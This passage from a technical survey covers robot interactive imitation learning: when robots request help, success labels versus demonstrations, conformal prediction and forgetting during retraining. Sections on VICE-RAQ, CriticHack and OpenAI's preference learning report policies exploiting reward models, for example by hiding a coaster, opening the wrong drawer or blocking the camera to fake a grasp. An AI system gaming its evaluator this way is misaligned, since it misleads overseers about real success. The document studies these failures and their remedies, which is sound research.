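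In the cup errand, this warning comes only when a particular grip starts to go wrong. Without discounting, the risk of failing the whole errand is 0.44 at the start, 0.43 just before the grip, and 0.05 once the cup is secure, so it barely changes as the robot approaches the grip. If the chance of success falls to 10% during the grip, the risk rises to 0.90. In the peg test, the situations that ThriftyDAgger marked as risky included a ring wedged against the side of the peg. A separate success estimate for each subgoal could warn earlier, because the risk of failing the grip is already 0.40 before it begins, compared with 0.01 for reaching the handle.

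#### The peg test

In the simulated peg task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Both steps are bottlenecks. All methods started from the same 30 demonstrations. The interactive methods each trained for 10,000 steps, with a person controlling the arm by keyboard during interventions. ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 0.01. Behaviour cloning received extra demonstrations, roughly matching the average amount of help the interactive methods requested. The researchers then ran each trained policy alone 100 times.

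| Method | Interventions per training episode | Teacher actions per training episode | Successes alone, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 3.9 | 19.8 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.5 | 13.2 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger (human-gated) | 1.5 | 20.3 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 0.8 | 35.1 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 1.0 | 7.8 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.9 | 43.6 | 73 |

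The training figures cover successful episodes only. ThriftyDAgger interrupted the person less often than the human-gated method, HG-DAgger, but kept them in control for more than twice as many actions. The person took 42% of the steps with ThriftyDAgger and 17% with HG-DAgger. Fewer, longer interventions are better if each interruption burdens the person heavily, which Hoque and colleagues examined separately in a user study.

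Some of the lead over HG-DAgger may come from the extra teaching data rather than from asking at better moments. The amount of data can't explain everything, because the version without novelty used 35.1 teacher actions per episode and still did worse than HG-DAgger. The gap between 73 and 57 is larger than chance variation over 100 trials would usually produce, although another training run might have given a different gap.

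Both versions with one signal removed had 49 successes, so each signal seems to contribute. But removing the risk signal also made the test for handing control back easier to pass, and teacher actions fell from 43.6 to 7.8 per episode. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the risk signal helped by starting interventions and how much by prolonging them.

#### The cable test

Hoque and colleagues also tested ThriftyDAgger on a surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs in a figure of eight. The policy's only input was small camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, the robot succeeded alone in 12 of 15 trials with ThriftyDAgger, 10 of 15 with HG-DAgger, and none with behaviour cloning. ThriftyDAgger used 15.2 teacher actions per successful training episode and HG-DAgger used 13.9. The difference between 12 and 10 successes could easily be due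 to chance. The results suggest that the robot's requests for help were about as useful as interventions that a person chose while watching the whole time.

### Learning when a person would step in

ThriftyDAgger assumes that a person would want to help when a situation is novel or risky. AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) instead uses the teacher's interventions to try to learn when the teacher would want to help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, which introduced AIM, uses a simulated car to show how ensemble disagreement can trigger requests at the wrong times. When the vehicle in front suddenly turned right, the car needed help, but the disagreement stayed too low to trigger a request. Later, the disagreement triggered a request on a curve that the car could handle.

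In the first two attempts, the teacher decides when to intervene. AIM then trains a network that scores actions, with a target of −1 for the teacher's recorded actions and +1 for learner actions that differ from the teacher's by more than a set distance. A high score means the teacher would probably step in. The training also spreads scores back to earlier steps, so the learner can ask before it makes a mistake. As the learner improves, fewer of its actions get a target of +1, so its scores fall. The learner asks for help when a score is higher than 95% of the scores from situations where it was in control.

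In the driving simulator, every method had 2,000 steps of teacher involvement, including time spent watching in the human-gated methods. On unseen roads, the AIM learner reached its destination in 82% of attempts, close to the teacher's 84%. HG-DAgger succeeded in 61%, EnsembleDAgger in 60%, ThriftyDAgger in 58% and behaviour cloning in 33%. Without the part that spreads scores backwards, AIM succeeded in 57%. In a grid world of four rooms, AIM succeeded 63% of the time after about 400 teacher steps, while ThriftyDAgger succeeded 42% of the time after 2,000.

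The teacher in AIM's experiments was a trained network, not a person. It stepped in whenever the learner's action was too far from its own, so AIM had to learn a simple and consistent rule. People may get distracted, or let a small error pass because they expect the learner to correct it. Because the rule is based on the distance between actions, it also has the same weakness as SafeDAgger in tasks where the required precision varies. The experiments show that a learner can predict interventions that follow such a rule, but they don't test whether it can predict a person's.

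### Triggers for large robot policies

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, which are large policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Training an ensemble of several copies takes a lot of compute. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead makes small changes to the weights of one trained model and measures how much the resulting actions differ.

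Other methods detect novelty from the model's internal features. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) measures how unusual a situation is using features that combine the image with the instruction. The system then uses this measure to choose whether to act at once, reason further or stop. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, reached up to 87.5%, and was 83% with 5% of the training data.

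TimelyDAgger monitors the features passed from the part of the model that interprets the scene to the part that generates movement. It learns the main patterns in these features from successful demonstrations, and the robot asks for help when its current features don't fit those patterns. Zhao and colleagues chose to monitor these features because a change in the image can appear long before the robot needs help, whereas erratic actions may appear only after a mistake.

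The method then adjusts its threshold after each intervention:

- If the teacher begins by reversing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late, so the threshold falls.
- If there was no such reversal and the policy would have acted much as the teacher did, the request probably came too early, so the threshold rises.
- Otherwise the threshold stays the same.

On 11 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded more often than the alternatives in most settings. Every method received the same number of teacher actions, so the comparison separates the effect of timing from the effect of the amount of data better than the peg test does. But TimelyDAgger has no rule for handing control back, so the teacher always finishes the attempt. On the cup errand, a teacher who took over at the grip would also have to wash the cup and put it on the shelf.

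A warning is useful only if it leaves time to respond. *LM-X* (2026) triggers an alarm when a policy's uncertainty rises suddenly, ignoring uncertainty that is high but stable. Across seven real-world tasks, the alarm came an average of 1.54 seconds before failure, at a threshold that caused false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. That is enough time to stop a robot arm, but rarely enough for a person to put down other work and take over. The robot therefore has to be able to wait safely, which LazyDAgger also assumes. Waiting is usually safe when the robot's hand is beside a cup, but not when the cup is already slipping.

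A learner may not need to ask a person every time it predicts a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a policy's internal states to predict what kind of failure is coming. The system pauses the policy, moves the gripper slightly, and then lets the policy resume. It moves the gripper sideways if it predicts a failed grasp, or towards the destination if it predicts a bad placement. In one example, this correction let a robot put a mug on top of a shelf when it would otherwise have left the mug on the table.

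### Confident mistakes

A learner may be most certain when it is wrong, in which case its uncertainty will not trigger a request for help, as happened with Chernova and Veloso's simulated car. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) reports a similar problem in large policies, which can look confident at most steps before a failure, with only brief spikes of uncertainty near its start. Successful attempts can also contain uncertain stretches during small, harmless adjustments.

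An ensemble doesn't fully solve this problem, because its members can all make the same mistake. If the handle was on the right in every demonstration, all the networks may confidently reach to the right when a cup's handle is on the left. Disagreement among the networks shows where the data leave the answer open, but it doesn't reveal errors that all of them learned from the data.

One response is to use the uncertainty signal more carefully. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* takes the highest uncertainty over short windows, because an average over the whole attempt hides brief spikes. It also gives more weight to rapid back-and-forth movements, which often accompany instability. These changes substantially improved failure prediction in simulation, but they can't help if uncertainty never spikes, and a spike at the start of a failure leaves little time to act.

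Another response is to train a separate model to predict when the policy's actions are unreliable. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared such a predictor with two simpler signals: how spread out the policy's action probabilities were, and how different the scene looked from stored demonstrations. The trained predictor gave the best balance between completing tasks and asking rarely. However, such a predictor may miss errors unlike any in its training data.

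#### Judging progress from outside

In Reward-DAgger, Li and colleagues use a separate general-purpose model to estimate the robot's progress, instead of relying on the policy's own confidence. The model scores progress from 0 to 1 based on the camera images and the instruction. The robot asks for help if progress drops sharply over a short window, as when a cup slips, or stays flat over a longer one, as when the gripper keeps missing. The drop must also exceed a minimum size, so that small fluctuations don't trigger a request. Because the system doesn't use the policy's internal states, its settings can stay the same as the policy improves.

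Li and colleagues measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures that trigger a request and the share of successes that don't. Reward-DAgger's best score was at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks, higher than the scores for ThriftyDAgger's signals and four other methods. A trained policy acted as the teacher in simulation. On four real tasks with a human teacher, Reward-DAgger also outperformed the alternatives in most settings.

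Even at this accuracy, false alarms can become a large share of requests as the learner improves. Suppose the system catches 96% of failures and wrongly interrupts 4% of successes. If 44 of 100 attempts would fail, it makes about 42 useful requests and 2 unnecessary ones. If only 5 would fail, it makes about 5 useful requests and 4 unnecessary ones.

The signal also comes late, because the robot asks only after progress has dropped or stayed flat for a whole window. By then the cup may already be falling. The progress model can also be wrong with high confidence. For example, it might count a cup held by the rim as progress.

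#### Checking at random

Random checks can find confident mistakes because their timing doesn't depend on any confidence estimate. If the learner is confidently wrong at 5% of steps, a teacher who checks 60 random steps has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these mistakes. If it is confidently wrong at only one step in 1,000, the teacher needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

Concentrating the checks on a bottleneck reduces the number needed. If the grip takes up 5 of the errand's 100 steps and all the confident mistakes happen there, an overall rate of one mistake in 1,000 steps means one in 50 within the grip, and about 150 checks are enough.

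## When is a success label enough, and when is a demonstration needed?

A success label is enough when the robot already succeeds occasionally and the teacher can see whether each attempt worked. If the robot almost never succeeds, it needs a demonstration, because it learns very little about what to do from a long run of "no" answers. The teacher can also help by naming the next subgoal when the robot can carry out each step but picks the wrong one, or by answering a clarifying question when the instruction was unclear.

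### What each kind of help provides

| Kind of help | Example for the cup | What the teacher needs | Of little use when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success label | Yes, the grip held | A clear view of the result | Nearly every attempt fails |
| Name of the next subgoal | Grip the cup before going to the sink | Knowledge of the right order | The robot can't carry out that subgoal |
| Answer to a clarifying question | The blue cup, not the green one | Knowledge of what they want | The instruction was already clear |
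| Demonstration | Steering the gripper onto the handle | Skill, and equipment such as a joystick | The teacher can't do the task with this robot |

A *bit* is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that a choice between two options provides at most one bit, and the same limit applies to a success label. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, a label provides on average

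$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 0.81 bits at a success rate of 25% but only 0.08 at 1%, where the teacher's answer is almost always a predictable "no". Naming one of four equally plausible subgoals provides two bits. A demonstration can provide far more, since it contains an action for every step.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) proposes that a learner request whichever kind of help it expects to be most informative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) applies a similar rule to individual questions, favouring those that the person can answer easily but whose answers the robot is unsure of. It also describes demonstrations as coarse information about what a person wants, which more specific questions can refine.

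However, both papers are about learning a person's goals. A robot may recognise a secure grip perfectly and still be unable to produce one. Even a lot of information about the goal can't replace a little about the movement, so a rule that counts only information about the goal would undervalue demonstrations at a hard subgoal.

### Waiting for the first success

The first success takes 100 attempts on average at a success rate of 1%, and four at 25%. Suppose the teacher needs 5 seconds to judge an attempt and 2 minutes to give a demonstration, including setting up the scene. Finding the first success then takes 500 seconds of judging at 1% and 20 seconds at 25%, and the two kinds of help take the teacher the same amount of time at a success rate of about 4%. Counting the robot's time favours the demonstration further, because 100 one-minute attempts take an hour and 40 minutes. The first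 success can also take much longer than average. At 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 attempts will all fail. Demonstrations can take several tries too, as they did for the people in Hou and Eiben's study.

Success labels can be enough for a task that rarely succeeds when the teacher labels each subgoal. If five subgoals each succeed 40% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 1% of the time, so labelling whole attempts would be nearly useless. But the learner needs only 2.5 attempts on average to complete the first subgoal once. If instead four subgoals almost always succeed and the fifth, the grip, succeeds 1% of the time, dividing the task doesn't help, and the teacher should demonstrate the grip.

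Even a robot that sometimes succeeds may learn slowly from labels, because one "yes" at the end doesn't show which of the earlier actions mattered. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, turn labels on whole attempts into a reward at every step. They train a classifier to distinguish situations and actions in successful attempts from those in failed ones. The reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

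$$r(s,a)=r_{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right),$$

where $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The terms $w^+$ and $w^-$ measure how often the same situation and action occurred in successful and failed attempts, $\lambda$ sets the weight of this extra reward, and clipping limits its size. If closing the fingers around the handle was three times as common in successes as in failures, the logarithm is about 1.1, so the robot earns a reward for doing it again before the cup is clean. In an environment without randomness, Tsao and colleagues proved that a policy which earns the most under this reward also succeeds as often as possible.

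In a test of the method, a real robot arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, and a person judged whether each attempt succeeded. The robot failed to improve on the first two tasks when these labels were the only reward, but it exceeded 80% success on all three with the step-by-step reward. It started from a policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings of other tasks and scenes, so these results don't show that labels can replace demonstrations altogether. The method also needs some successful attempts to compare with the failures.

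In a simulated test where the learner started from scratch with 200 demonstrations, the method did about as well as an older one that ignored the labels and used the demonstrations as its examples of success. Tsao and colleagues suggest this was partly because the learner's initial success rate was zero, so both methods had similar examples.

### VICE-RAQ

Asking a person for success labels in robot learning from images goes back to Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*. Their method, VICE-RAQ, uses no demonstrations. They argue that steering a robot remotely or moving its arm by hand is unintuitive for most people, and that showing a robot how to do a task defeats the purpose of letting it find out by trial and error. The method works as follows:

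1. The teacher provides images of successful outcomes, such as a mug standing on a coaster.
2. A classifier learns to estimate the probability that an image shows success.
3. The robot practises by reinforcement learning, with the logarithm of that probability as its reward.
4. At fixed intervals, the robot shows the teacher the image that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question. The teacher answers yes or no.
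5. The classifier trains on the updated examples, and practice continues.

The logarithm helps because it often rises gradually as the robot gets closer to the goal. If the estimated probability goes from 0.01 to 0.1 to 0.9, the reward goes from −4.6 to −2.3 to −0.1, so the robot can detect progress before it first succeeds.

#### Why ask about the likeliest success?

The classifier is reliable only on images similar to its training data, but reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. If the classifier gives a success probability of 0.98 to any image in which the robot's arm hides the coaster, the robot will learn to hide the coaster. Singh and colleagues call this *exploitation* of the classifier, and further practice reinforces the mistake.

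Active learning often selects the example about which the classifier is most uncertain. Singh and colleagues tried this and got poor results. An image with a probability of 0.5 gets a reward of −0.69, while the hidden coaster gets −0.02, so the policy moves towards the hidden coaster. Asking about the uncertain image would not correct the hidden coaster's high score. The robot needs accurate labels for the images its policy is moving towards, and only a high-scoring image can be a false success. The robot also has plenty of failures already, so it rarely needs a teacher to identify more.

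The VICE part of the method, which comes from an earlier system, treats every situation the robot visits as a negative example. If the robot keeps hiding the coaster, the classifier is trained on many such images as negatives and lowers their score. But the robot's real successes also become negatives. The teacher's "yes" answers counteract this by adding those images to the positive examples. A "no" adds nothing in the combined method, because the image is already a negative. The questions are therefore most useful once the robot sometimes succeeds. Until then, the robot relies on the initial images.

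#### Results on a real robot

Singh and colleagues tested VICE-RAQ on a robot arm whose only input was small camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box without wrinkles, and insert a book into an empty slot on a shelf. The teacher provided 80 example images for each task. They compared VICE-RAQ with RAQ, which used the questions without the automatic negatives; VICE, which used the negatives without the questions; and an ordinary classifier, which used neither. The table gives success rates over ten trials per task.

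| Task | Questions | Practice | VICE-RAQ | RAQ | VICE | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the mug | 25 | 1.5 hours | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape the cloth | 50 | 4 hours | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Shelve the book | 75 | 3 hours | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The questions helped a lot with pushing the mug, but VICE draped the cloth just as well without them. On the bookshelf, the gap between 100% and 60% could be due to chance, since each figure rests on ten trials. In simulation, where each method had five training runs per task, VICE-RAQ clearly outperformed the others at opening a door and picking up a ball, but VICE without questions did as well at pushing. The experiments show that a few dozen labels can turn failure into success, but not that every task needs them.

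The bookshelf task also shows an advantage of success labels over a single demonstration or goal image. Several slots were empty, and the robot learned to use different ones depending on where it started, usually the nearest. A goal image would have limited it to one slot.

Answering 25 to 75 questions takes little effort, but one arrived about every two and a half to five minutes, so the teacher had to stay within reach for the whole practice session. Singh and colleagues still considered about 50 questions per run too many and suggested that better estimates of the classifier's uncertainty might reduce the number. Their method also learned each task separately, even when tasks had much in common.

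### What has replaced it

Later systems tend to use people for demonstrations and corrections and leave more of the judging to software. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes SERL as a complete system for reinforcement learning on real robots, and HIL-SERL as adding a person's interventions to the data the robot learns from. In the experiments in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both systems started with 20 demonstrations per task. The paper's method, AutoSERL, used one demonstration and replaced the person's interventions with automatic ones. It reached a 100% success rate at least as quickly as HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. The starting positions did not vary in these tests, which makes a single demonstration more likely to be enough.

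Software can also provide the success label. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a detector using only the robot's own cameras and sensors decides when each of four real tasks is complete. In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations* (2021), Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues trained a classifier on five demonstrations per task. The teacher moved the robot's hands and touched a sensor on its head when the task was done, which labelled every earlier image as unfinished and every later one as successful. Average accuracy was 97.3% on five kitchen tasks and 95.5% on ten others, and doubling the number of demonstrations added little. However, the negative examples were unfinished moments in good demonstrations, so the test shows that the classifier can recognise a finished task, but not that it can detect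 a failed attempt that looks finished.

General-purpose vision-language models can judge success without task-specific labels. *TOPReward* (2026) computes a score from the probabilities such a model assigns to its answers. Across 279 robot attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time. But accurate ranking doesn't guarantee that a policy trained on the score will do what the person wants.

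### Exploiting newer judges

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* that robot policies still exploit current reward models, which score attempts from camera images and an instruction. They used a reward model called Robometer to train a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the share of attempts that opened the upper drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of success, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer attempts by only 1.6, which could be chance.

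Robometer, the reward model, barely separated the right drawer from the wrong one. It still separated successes from failures fairly well overall, because most failures were attempts that achieved little and scored low. Checking its overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking only whether success was rising.

Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard model of reinforcement learning that rewards high scores but penalises departures from the initial policy. Such training changes the probability of each attempt $\tau$ to

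$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is its initial probability, $r$ its score, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. At first, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and all attempts 0.32. As a simplified example, suppose every attempt scored exactly the average for its type and $\beta$ was 0.5. Successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. The policy thus exploits the reward model even though the right drawer scores higher than the wrong one.

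The same thing happened on a real robot, in 120 trials for each kind of training. The robot opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time before training against a reward, 24.2% after training in simulation with Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

This explanation suggests a check before training. The robot runs its initial policy, a person labels the outcomes, and the reward model scores the attempts. If a kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace, training will probably make it more common. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. It predicted correctly in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training.

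Luo and colleagues also found a remedy for training in simulation. After each attempt, the system puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, re-renders the images and scores the new ones. The initial policy's wrong-drawer attempts then averaged 0.19, below the 0.27 average for all its attempts, because the new images show the upper drawer where it started. With this change, the real robot opened the wrong drawer 10.8% of the time and succeeded about as often as before. A robot training in a real kitchen can't re-render the scene so easily, so a person would have to label more of its high-scoring attempts.

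### When failure looks like success

People can be fooled too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to block the camera's view of the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More choices from the same viewpoint would have rewarded the same behavior. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth.

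Automatic judges make similar mistakes. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The judges did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved and poorly when it depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully inserted. None scored above 0.60 on an assembly task of that kind. The test didn't include the strongest models available in late 2026, which may do better.

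Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning from the best open model and found that it tended to label attempts successful when the images were unclear. In one case, one camera appeared to show grapes in the gripper, but two others showed them still on the table. The model labeled the attempt a success even though it had all three views.

Extra camera views therefore help only if the judge uses them. Cropping the images to the area that decides the outcome raised the best model's average score from 0.773 to 0.797. A majority vote of the three best judges made a similarly small difference.

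#### How false successes accumulate

When a system trains on successful attempts, a false success does more harm than a missed one because the robot then copies a failure. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studies how to find false successes that the robot's own detector has accepted. In simulation, measurements of the robot's movements could help separate real successes from false ones, but the useful differences in speed were about one part in a thousand, which a real robot's sensors would probably miss.

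The harm is greatest when the robot rarely succeeds. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains a robot on imagined attempts and uses a classifier to judge them. On 500 simulator videos, the classifier was right 468 times. It rejected 8 of 276 successes and accepted 24 of 224 failures (10.7%). The table shows what would happen if those error rates stayed the same for robots of different ability.

| Robot's real success rate | Attempts accepted, out of 1,000 | Share of accepted attempts that are false |
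|---|---|---|
| 1% | 116 | 92% |
| 25% | 323 | 25% |
| 60% | 625 | 7% |

When a robot succeeds in only 1% of its attempts, training it on the attempts the classifier accepts would mostly teach it to copy failures, even though the classifier is 93.6% accurate on a balanced test. Automatic labels are therefore least reliable when successes are rare, which is also when a demonstration is most useful.

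#### Making labels more reliable

*VLAW* (2026) found that a vision-language model prompted for a plain yes or no labeled too many failed attempts as successes. Accepting an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false successes. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, which is a problem for a robot that has few of them.

Waiting before labeling an attempt can also help. The detector in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* accepts a grasp only if the gripper is closed and the object stays in view for five consecutive detections. This filters out brief mistakes, but not mistakes caused by a view that is misleading throughout the attempt. For the cup, the robot could try to lift it before anyone labels the grip, since an empty gripper would leave the cup on the table.

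A person who has time to check only a few automatic labels should mostly check the highest-scoring attempts, for the reason Singh and colleagues gave. Developers also need a separate measure of the result. *GroundedDream* uses its classifier for training but measures final performance by running the policy and checking success independently, so the classifier's mistakes don't inflate the reported success rate.

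### Choosing between a question and an intervention

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) have a robot choose what kind of help to request while it works. Their method, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, distinguishes between cases where the robot doesn't know what the person wants and cases where it can't do it. If a person asks for the cup to go "in a bin" and there are two bins, a short answer is enough. If the robot knows which bin to use but all its planned movements would miss, it needs someone to take control.

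The robot samples ten possible movements from its policy, and a *world model* predicts the camera images each would produce. A vision-language model describes the predicted results in words. The system merges identical descriptions into a list of options and adds "none of the above". The vision-language model then estimates how likely each option is to be what the person wants. To make it less overconfident, the system has it first list the possible meanings of the instruction and then judge the options under each.

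The system keeps only the options whose probability is above a threshold, and the remaining set determines what the robot does:

- If one movement remains, the robot carries it out.
- If several options remain, it asks the person what they meant.
- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take control, and later trains on the correction.

#### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold using past cases with known answers. Suppose that on nine past instructions, the model gave the right option these probabilities: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. To include the right option at least 80% of the time, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.30, the second-lowest value.

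The 80% comes from ranking the new case and the nine old ones by the probability assigned to the right option. If the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. The threshold excludes the right option only if the new case takes one of the two lowest places, which happens 20% of the time.

Suppose the model gives the left bin 0.50, the right bin 0.40 and "none of the above" 0.10 for a new instruction. Both bins pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the left bin had 0.90 and nothing else passed, the robot would act without asking. The method can tolerate an overconfident model because the model's past errors lower the threshold, but the robot then asks more questions.

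Yuan and colleagues calibrated their system on 80 pairs of starting situations and instructions, half of them ambiguous, with a target of 85%. Each task involved two or three decisions, so they used the lowest probability of any correct option across the task. This is meant to keep every acceptable option in the set, so the robot asks instead of guessing. *Robots That Ask For Help* also uses conformal prediction, but it aims to include at least one acceptable option and assumes the robot can carry out whichever plan it chooses.

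The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- New situations and instructions come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.
- The world model predicts the results correctly, and the descriptions match them.
- The 85% is an average over all cases, so the rate could be lower for ambiguous instructions and higher for clear ones.

It also covers only whether the set contains the correct options. A robot that asked about everything would satisfy it, and so could one that chose the right movement but dropped the cup. The system must also recalibrate after the robot trains on corrections, because the robot's possible movements have changed.

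#### Results

The main real-world test was to put a cup in one of two bins. Yuan and colleagues' method needed human help on 6% of steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger, where the person decides when to intervene, and 16% for EnsembleDAgger, where disagreement between networks triggers a request for help. On a block-insertion task, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%, respectively.

These rates count a clarifying question as one step, however long the person takes to answer, because answering is easier than controlling the robot. They also leave out calibration, which on the cup task required correct answers for two decisions in each of the 80 cases. The small advantage over HG-DAgger on the block task could disappear under a different way of counting, though HG-DAgger's figure leaves out the time the person spends watching.

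On 20 ambiguous instructions for the cup, the robot succeeded 50% of the time using the same kind of model without calibration or questions. Asking for clarification raised this to 65%, and training on the interventions raised it to 80%. Each gain is three trials, so its size is uncertain. The test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions. This satisfies the method's main assumption, but people at home may phrase requests in ways that no calibration list includes.

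## How do a few answers become a reliable skill?

A handful of demonstrations or corrections gives the robot a starting point, but to become reliable it usually has to practise the hard step many times, ideally with a reward for that step alone. Some methods leave the rest of the policy unchanged during this practice, because retraining all of it can spoil steps that already worked.

### Copying the demonstration

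The simplest way to use a demonstration is to add it to the training data and repeat the behaviour cloning. How much this helps depends on the task. In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) cloned a policy for putting a peg in a hole, which succeeded 36% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 84% after 100. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a robot flip an object in a pan. Behaviour cloning succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200, while reinforcement learning reached 100% on the same robot.

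### Practising from just before the hard step

A demonstration also gives an agent situations to start practising from. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) recorded about 15 minutes of play and had an agent practise first from near the end, then from progressively earlier points, as in Hou and Eiben's curriculum. They moved the starting point back a little whenever at least 20% of the agent's attempts scored as well as the demonstration had from there.

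Suppose a task needs one exact sequence of 20 actions, with two choices at each step. Random attempts from the beginning succeed about once in a million. An agent that starts one step from the end succeeds half the time, and each time its starting point moves back a step, it has only one new action to learn. Total practice grows roughly with the square of the number of steps (400 for 20 steps) instead of doubling with every added step.

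The agent finally scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the demonstration. The single demonstration had removed most of the need for exploration, but the agent still needed about 50 billion game frames of practice. The skill was also fragile, and the agent's average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions.

*DiscoDemo* (2026) uses a stricter rule for simulated robots. The robot practises from 20 demonstrations, and the starting point in each one moves earlier only after nine of the last ten attempts from there have succeeded. Once the robot can complete half of the demonstrations from their beginnings, it switches to the task's ordinary starting positions.

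All these methods rely on resetting the scene to a chosen situation. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) works backwards from a goal without a demonstration. It also assumes that the robot can get from the goal to the starting situations and back. This assumption fails if the cup can break. In a real kitchen, it may be enough to restore one situation, such as an upright cup with the open gripper beside it.

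### Why retraining everything can do harm

One network usually controls every step of a task. Training it only on new examples of gripping can ruin its ability to wash, because the parameters change to improve the grip and the data contains no washing examples to prevent the damage. This loss of old skills is called *catastrophic forgetting*. If retraining raised the grip's success rate from 0.60 to 0.90 but lowered washing's from 0.98 to 0.65, the cup errand would still succeed only 56% of the time.

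In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), a policy fine-tuned on expert demonstrations of new tasks succeeded at those tasks 93% of the time, but its success on earlier tasks fell from 90.8% to 16.6%, and to zero on six of them. Rehearsing the old tasks during training reduced this loss. *RECALL* reports the same problem with demonstrations of recovery from difficult situations. These demonstrations are useful because they concentrate on what the policy does badly, but they therefore leave out most of what it does well. Mixing in the original data preserved the old skills.

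Forgetting is not inevitable. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) reports severe forgetting when a policy simply learned from one set of real demonstrations after another, but also cites work in which reinforcement learning on the robot's own attempts avoided this. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more optimistic about large pretrained policies. Replaying old data is a sensible precaution, but it adds training and requires access to those data.

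### A small correction on a fixed policy

*Residual learning* leaves the existing policy frozen and trains a second, smaller policy to adjust its actions:

$$a = a_{\text{base}} + a_{\text{res}} .$$

If the frozen policy closes the gripper five millimetres too far to the left, the *residual policy* only has to learn a five-millimetre shift to the right. It can start with an output of zero, so the robot initially behaves as before.

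Freezing the base policy prevents forgetting, but a bad residual can still spoil a good movement. Iavorskaia and colleagues tested residual learning without human guidance on five insertion and cable tasks, starting from 100 demonstrations. Policies cloned from that many demonstrations succeeded 60% to 92% of the time. With the unguided residual, success was 4% on one task and zero on the others after 20 to 45 minutes of training. In Luo and colleagues' tests, residual learning reached 97% success on flipping the object but zero on inserting a memory card and fitting a car dashboard panel. They attribute the failures to weak base policies on tasks that need precision.

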